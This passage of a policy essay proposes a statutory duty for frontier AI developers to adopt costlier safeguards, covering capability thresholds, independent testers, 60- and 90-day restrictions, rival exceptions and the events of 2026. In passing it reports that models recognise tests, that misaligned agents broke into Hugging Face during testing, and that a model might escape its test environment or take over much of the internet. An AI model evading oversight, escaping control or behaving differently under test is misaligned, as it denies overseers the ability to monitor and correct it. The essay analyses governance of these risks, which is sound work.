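Some proposals stop being no-regrets measures when governments apply them too widely. The ten extra staff would cost a large company almost nothing, but they would take 40 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that earns 10 million dollars. Casper and colleagues answer that their policies are much lighter than restrictions on products, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to carry out even the most burdensome of them. That answers the objection for those three companies, but not for a university laboratory or a new competitor. Thresholds based on revenue or computation protect small developers, but they could miss one with a dangerous model. For a paperwork requirement, that risk is probably worth taking, because a company that has not trained a very capable model poses little danger.

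Publishing too much can also do harm. A full account of how a developer protects its weights would help thieves, and a full report of a biological test might help a poisoner. Casper and colleagues suggest publishing edited documents, giving the authorities complete ones, and asking only for general information about security. This solves most of the problem, but one office would then hold the secrets of every leading developer and would need security as good as theirs. A government that can't provide that level of security should collect less.

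False reassurance is harder to price. A test certificate may look free, but it can make officials relax. In the earlier model of waiting, the chance that the danger was real was 2 per cent and the damage was 1,000. If a reassuring certificate lowers the chance of a timely response by ten percentage points, the average loss rises by about

0.02 × 0.1 × 1000 = 2,

which is a lot compared with the price of 5 for full safeguards.

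This could easily happen with frontier AI, because models can sometimes recognise a test. Professional standards are also weak. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most AI standards date from before general-purpose models, that most organisations do not systematically list how people could misuse their systems, and that some new safety practices may undermine established risk management. An official certificate that a model is "safe" therefore fails this section's test at present. Publishing particular test results, with a note on what the tests could not detect, is much less likely to mislead.

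Compulsory labels on AI-generated pictures and text, another of the 15 policies, have a similar weakness. They help investigators trace material that honest companies produce, but a forger can use a model that adds no label or remove the label later. People who have learned to look for labels may then trust the forgery more.

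## How could a duty to adopt costlier safeguards be written?

Some safeguards would be a waste if the danger from frontier AI proved small, because customers would have waited for a useful product and gained nothing. For example, a government can license frontier models, so that nobody may release one without an agency's approval. It can also hold back a particular model until the developer fixes a problem, or limit training, for instance by making a company wait before it uses one model to build the next. Several developers can also slow down together.

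If a model would bring in an extra 1 billion dollars a year, waiting 60 to 90 days costs its developer between 164 and 247 million dollars, before counting what customers lose. Partly because of this cost, Anthropic's licensing proposal of June 2026 covers only the biggest companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over 500 million dollars from AI or spend over 1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as aviation authorities inspect aircraft before they fly.

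Principle 15 only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, so it doesn't create a duty to adopt costlier safeguards. A legislature that wants to impose that duty on developers has to decide when it begins, which reasons for refusing are valid, and when a restriction ends.

### If-then commitments and their record

An if-then commitment could set when the duty begins. This is a promise to adopt a stated safeguard once a stated capability or warning sign appears. OpenAI's framework, for example, defines a "High" level in biology as meaningful help to novices in making known biological threats. The company promises not to release a model at that level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

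People who disagree about how likely the danger is can sign the same commitment, and the company makes it before it has a finished product to sell.

An if-then plan works only if people can tell when its trigger has been met. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate policy, in which players pooled money to avert a shared catastrophe. When they did not know where the threshold was, co-operation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Mengesha proposes a public register where companies and agencies would file their if-then plans. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

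So far companies have mostly written these promises for themselves. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve published frameworks, of which nine set capability thresholds and eight gave conditions for halting development. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that companies chose the thresholds ad hoc and gave little justification. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found many commitments too vague to show whether a company had kept them. A company that adopted every best practice of its peers would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

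In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training a model that passed a given threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In July a panel of seven experts found in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

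A later, more dramatic version appears in a caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, which says that nine of the 12 leading companies had set thresholds, "only to move the goalposts" under competitive pressure. The caption gives no source and probably merges two findings. METR counted nine companies with thresholds. The claim about moving the goalposts comes from the July panel, which was describing only four companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the panel's finding in nearly the same words as the caption.

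The larger figure is also hard to reconcile with *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected every public version of the twelve frameworks. It found that only six of METR's nine companies had issued a second labelled version, though some companies replaced files without relabelling them. The well-supported claim is that nine companies set thresholds and at least four retreated from promises to pause.

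Three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced between versions weakened or removed a commitment, though Zhu counted a commitment that moved in both directions as weakened, which raises the figure. The companies' published accounts failed to identify 64 per cent of the material changes on a strict test and 30 per cent on a lenient one, and they disclosed weakenings less often than strengthenings. A language model did the first round of coding, and no second person checked it independently. Some of the changes may have been sensible corrections, since a threshold chosen by guesswork may well be wrong, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of that. Under a statutory duty, someone other than the company could set the trigger and decide on any change to it.

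### When the duty begins

> The duty begins when a frontier model reaches a level of dangerous capability that the regulator has published in advance, or when an incident shows that a model has escaped its operators' control. If competent tests cannot settle whether a model has reached the level, the regulator assumes for up to 60 days that it has, and then decides on the best estimate.

Publishing the level in advance stops both sides from moving it once a model is ready. Ambiguous results are common, and without the 60 days a developer would gain by running a test too small to show anything. An outside regulator can also settle arguments over wording before a release. For example, The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that the dispute over OpenAI's coding model depended on whether its "High" rating for cybersecurity required further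 safeguards. California can already fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but a court would have to interpret wording that the developer wrote.

Developers can fairly object that any threshold would be arbitrary, because no accepted method converts a test score into an amount of danger. Speed limits, by contrast, rest on a century of crash data. This objection is a good reason to make the first consequence of crossing a threshold mild, such as more tests and a short wait. It is a weaker reason to have no threshold, since the alternative is to set one in the week before a launch.

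### Which reasons count

> Neither the regulator nor the developer may refuse or postpone a safeguard because experts disagree about how likely the harm is. Either may object, with evidence, that the safeguard would not work, would cost more than the danger justifies or would create a comparable danger.

The first sentence applies the Principle 15 rule to companies as well as governments. The second keeps the objections the rule has always allowed.

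A clever lawyer will recast the uncertainty as an argument about cost. Suppose the model could enable an attack that does 100 billion dollars of damage, and the 90-day wait, which costs 247 million dollars, would halve the chance of such an attack. The wait is then worth its cost if the chance without it is above about 0.5 per cent. A developer that calls the wait too expensive is therefore claiming that the chance is lower, and it has to state and defend its figure, which is harder than pointing out that scientists disagree. If nobody can defend any figure, the regulator has to use its judgement, however the duty is drafted.

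### How strict the safeguard may be

> The regulator must choose the least restrictive safeguard that is likely to work. It must consider limiting who may use a model, and for what, before it delays a release. It may limit training or internal use only if the danger arises before release.

Most of the danger from misuse comes from customers, so limits on customers are usually enough to address it. To guard against loss of control, the regulator also needs some power over what happens inside the company. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested, so withholding them from the public would not have prevented the break-in.

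Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed a fairly detailed version. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Amodei wants to require risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using new models to help build their successors. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

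Regulators may go beyond mild safeguards, because voters blame officials who allow a disaster but rarely those who delay a medicine by a year. Heavy lobbying pushes the other way, and it is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger.

### Who produces the evidence

> The regulator chooses an independent tester. The developer pays for the tests and gives the tester the same access as its own staff. If the developer refuses, the regulator may presume that the model has the dangerous capability. If the developer co-operates, the regulator must show that a restriction is justified.

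The World Charter for Nature would have made developers prove that their products were safe, which nobody can do for a frontier model. This clause requires developers only to hand over the means of finding out whether a model is safe, because they hold nearly all the evidence. The ICJ reasoned similarly in Corfu Channel, in which Albania controlled the place where any proof lay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for "embedded evaluators" and points out that banks already work with government supervisors in the building.

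Few organisations can test a frontier model competently, and those that can usually depend on developers for access. Letting the regulator choose the tester reduces that dependence but does not create more testers. Outsiders with access to every leading laboratory would also be an obvious target for spies.

### When a restriction ends

> A restriction ends after 90 days unless the regulator renews it and publishes its reasons. The regulator reviews its capability levels at least once a year. Anyone who changes a level or a safeguard must list every change and state whether each strengthens or weakens protection.

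Because the time limit makes a restriction easy to withdraw, the regulator can impose one on weaker evidence. The yearly review matches Anthropic's June proposal. Zhu proposes the list of changes as a remedy. California already requires large developers to justify a material change to their framework within 30 days, but the justification need not mention everything that changed.

The deadlines may be too short for the regulator. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* reports that each of the two companies releases a new model roughly every four to six weeks. If every model triggered the duty, each company would have two or three under restriction at any time. An overworked agency would then either renew every restriction or let them all lapse, so it would need enough staff to judge each case separately.

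### What happens if rivals do not follow

> The government must seek equivalent duties in other countries. If a rival has already made an equally capable model available without the safeguard, the regulator may relax a restriction to the extent that it no longer reduces the danger. Duties on testing, reporting and security still apply.

Anthropic's retreat in February suggests that a promise without such a clause doesn't last. But the clause could easily undo the whole duty, since every company can point to another that lacks the safeguard. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's version lets it lower a safeguard if someone else passes the threshold without one, which Mengesha calls a relaxation of commitments.

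The draft limits the damage from the exception in two ways. The regulator decides whether it applies, and the decision depends on the kind of danger. If a rival's model already gives anyone detailed help with a poison, holding back a second one protects few people. But the exception would hardly ever apply to loss of control, because a rival's recklessness doesn't make the company's own model safer, and a second uncontrolled system would add to the danger.

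Rivals who agree to slow down need a way to check that the others are complying. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and publish how much of it goes into making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent, and 51 per cent then goes to serving customers. They concede that the basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think stronger audits could hold the error to about 6 per cent, which would be accurate enough to detect a company that had made no cut.

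### The draft and the events of 2026

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a "voluntary framework" that would give the American government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Early access is a good way to gather evidence, but a voluntary scheme attaches no consequence to a bad result. In early November the government was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders could not judge what would count as a bad result.

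On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, which the company had released to the public only days before. The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns* reports that officials lifted the order on 30 June and the models returned the next day. The episode shows that a government can take a frontier model off the market within days of its release and let it return within three weeks.

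This use of export controls is a poor precedent for the draft. Officials cited national security, and the company had no published threshold to check its models against beforehand. Export controls restrict what foreigners may obtain, so they don't fit a domestic attacker or a model that escapes its developer.

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development. On 12 September Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for pacing development because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and because the Hugging Face break-in showed what misaligned agents could do together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

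The plan has three steps. First, each company admits embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei insists that limiting the pace does not mean halting development.

The heads of the other leading laboratories backed Amodei within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to admit evaluators too. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI had already paused training of its newest model for just over two weeks, and its largest planned run was reportedly still on hold.

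The governments that mattered most were hostile to the plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* records Trump's answer that "whoever wins AI wins" and a charge in China's Global Times that the plan was meant to curb Chinese AI. The third step therefore had no partner in either government.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all. This objection is strong against companies setting the pace but weaker against a regulator doing so. Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, moves well toward that approach by proposing that authorities be able to block models that lack safeguards to match their abilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier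 Essay*, notes that Amodei also wants states to be free to go further and companies to remain liable for harm. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which is decent evidence that a leading company can bear a delay. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think this is much too little and have proposed a ban on AI that exceeds human abilities.

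The White House chose self-regulation. On 29 September six companies signed a joint commitment with Trump to adopt internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it has no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply. The draft's clause on evidence settles these points. The signatories also set no capability level at which anyone must act. A Senate bill reported in September would go further, with a legal duty of care and a government power to block unsafe models, but Common Dreams expected no progress before the new Congress sits in January 2027.

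On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He will use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so it is a sensible place to seek reciprocity. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. The climate convention also began with principles, and the countries that wanted binding targets waited years for them.

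### Agreements between competitors

If the leading developers agree among themselves to delay their next models by six months, none loses customers to the others, and customers keep paying for older models. Whatever their motives, the developers are behaving like a cartel, which competition law exists to prevent.

In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. Huijts thinks carefully structured talks on common safety standards may be lawful, provided they do not keep new companies out. An agreement to limit output or protect incumbents would be much riskier. Amodei calls some of the coordination "legally challenging" and wants the American government to grant exemptions. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption before they start.

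Both are probably right about different things, since a company can admit evaluators without asking anybody, but a joint limit on the pace needs government backing. The draft mostly avoids the problem because the regulator decides on each model separately, and a company that delays a release to comply with the law has made no agreement with its rivals.

### A model with ambiguous results

Suppose a developer plans to release a model next month. Under the regulator's published level for biology, a model reaches the level if it raises the share of novices who complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks by 10 percentage points, compared with novices who have only the internet. In the developer's trial, 12 of 40 novices succeeded with the model and 7 of 40 without it. That is a rise of 12.5 points, but the trial is so small that the true effect could lie anywhere between about −6 and +31.

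The result is ambiguous, so the duty applies for up to 60 days. The developer objects that harmless tasks are a poor guide to weapon-making. The regulator rejects this objection because it only raises doubt about the danger. The developer also offers to release the model on time with a filter that refuses detailed questions about pathogens unless the user is a verified researcher. This is a good objection to a full delay, and the regulator accepts it once the independent tester has tried and failed to get round the filter. If biology customers would have brought in 5 per cent of the model's revenue of 1 billion dollars a year, the 60 days cost the developer about 8 million dollars instead of 164 million.

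Meanwhile, the tester repeats the trial with 200 novices in each group, though recruiting that many in 60 days is difficult. If 42 succeed with the model and 38 without it, the true effect is probably below 10 points and the filter can be removed. If 60 succeed with the model and 38 without it, the estimated effect is 11 points, with a range of about 3 to 19. That result is still ambiguous, but the 60 days are over, so the regulator relies on the estimate and keeps the filter in place for 90 days. It must then renew the requirement or let it lapse.

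By then, a foreign company might have published the weights of a model that does equally well in the same trial. A poisoner could use that model instead, so the regulator may drop the filter requirement, but the developer must still finish the trial and report it.

The answer would be different if the ambiguous test had been about the model's attempts to escape its test environment. A filter on customers would do nothing about a danger that begins on the developer's own servers, so the regulator would have to look at which staff and systems the model could reach, even if a rival abroad were reckless.
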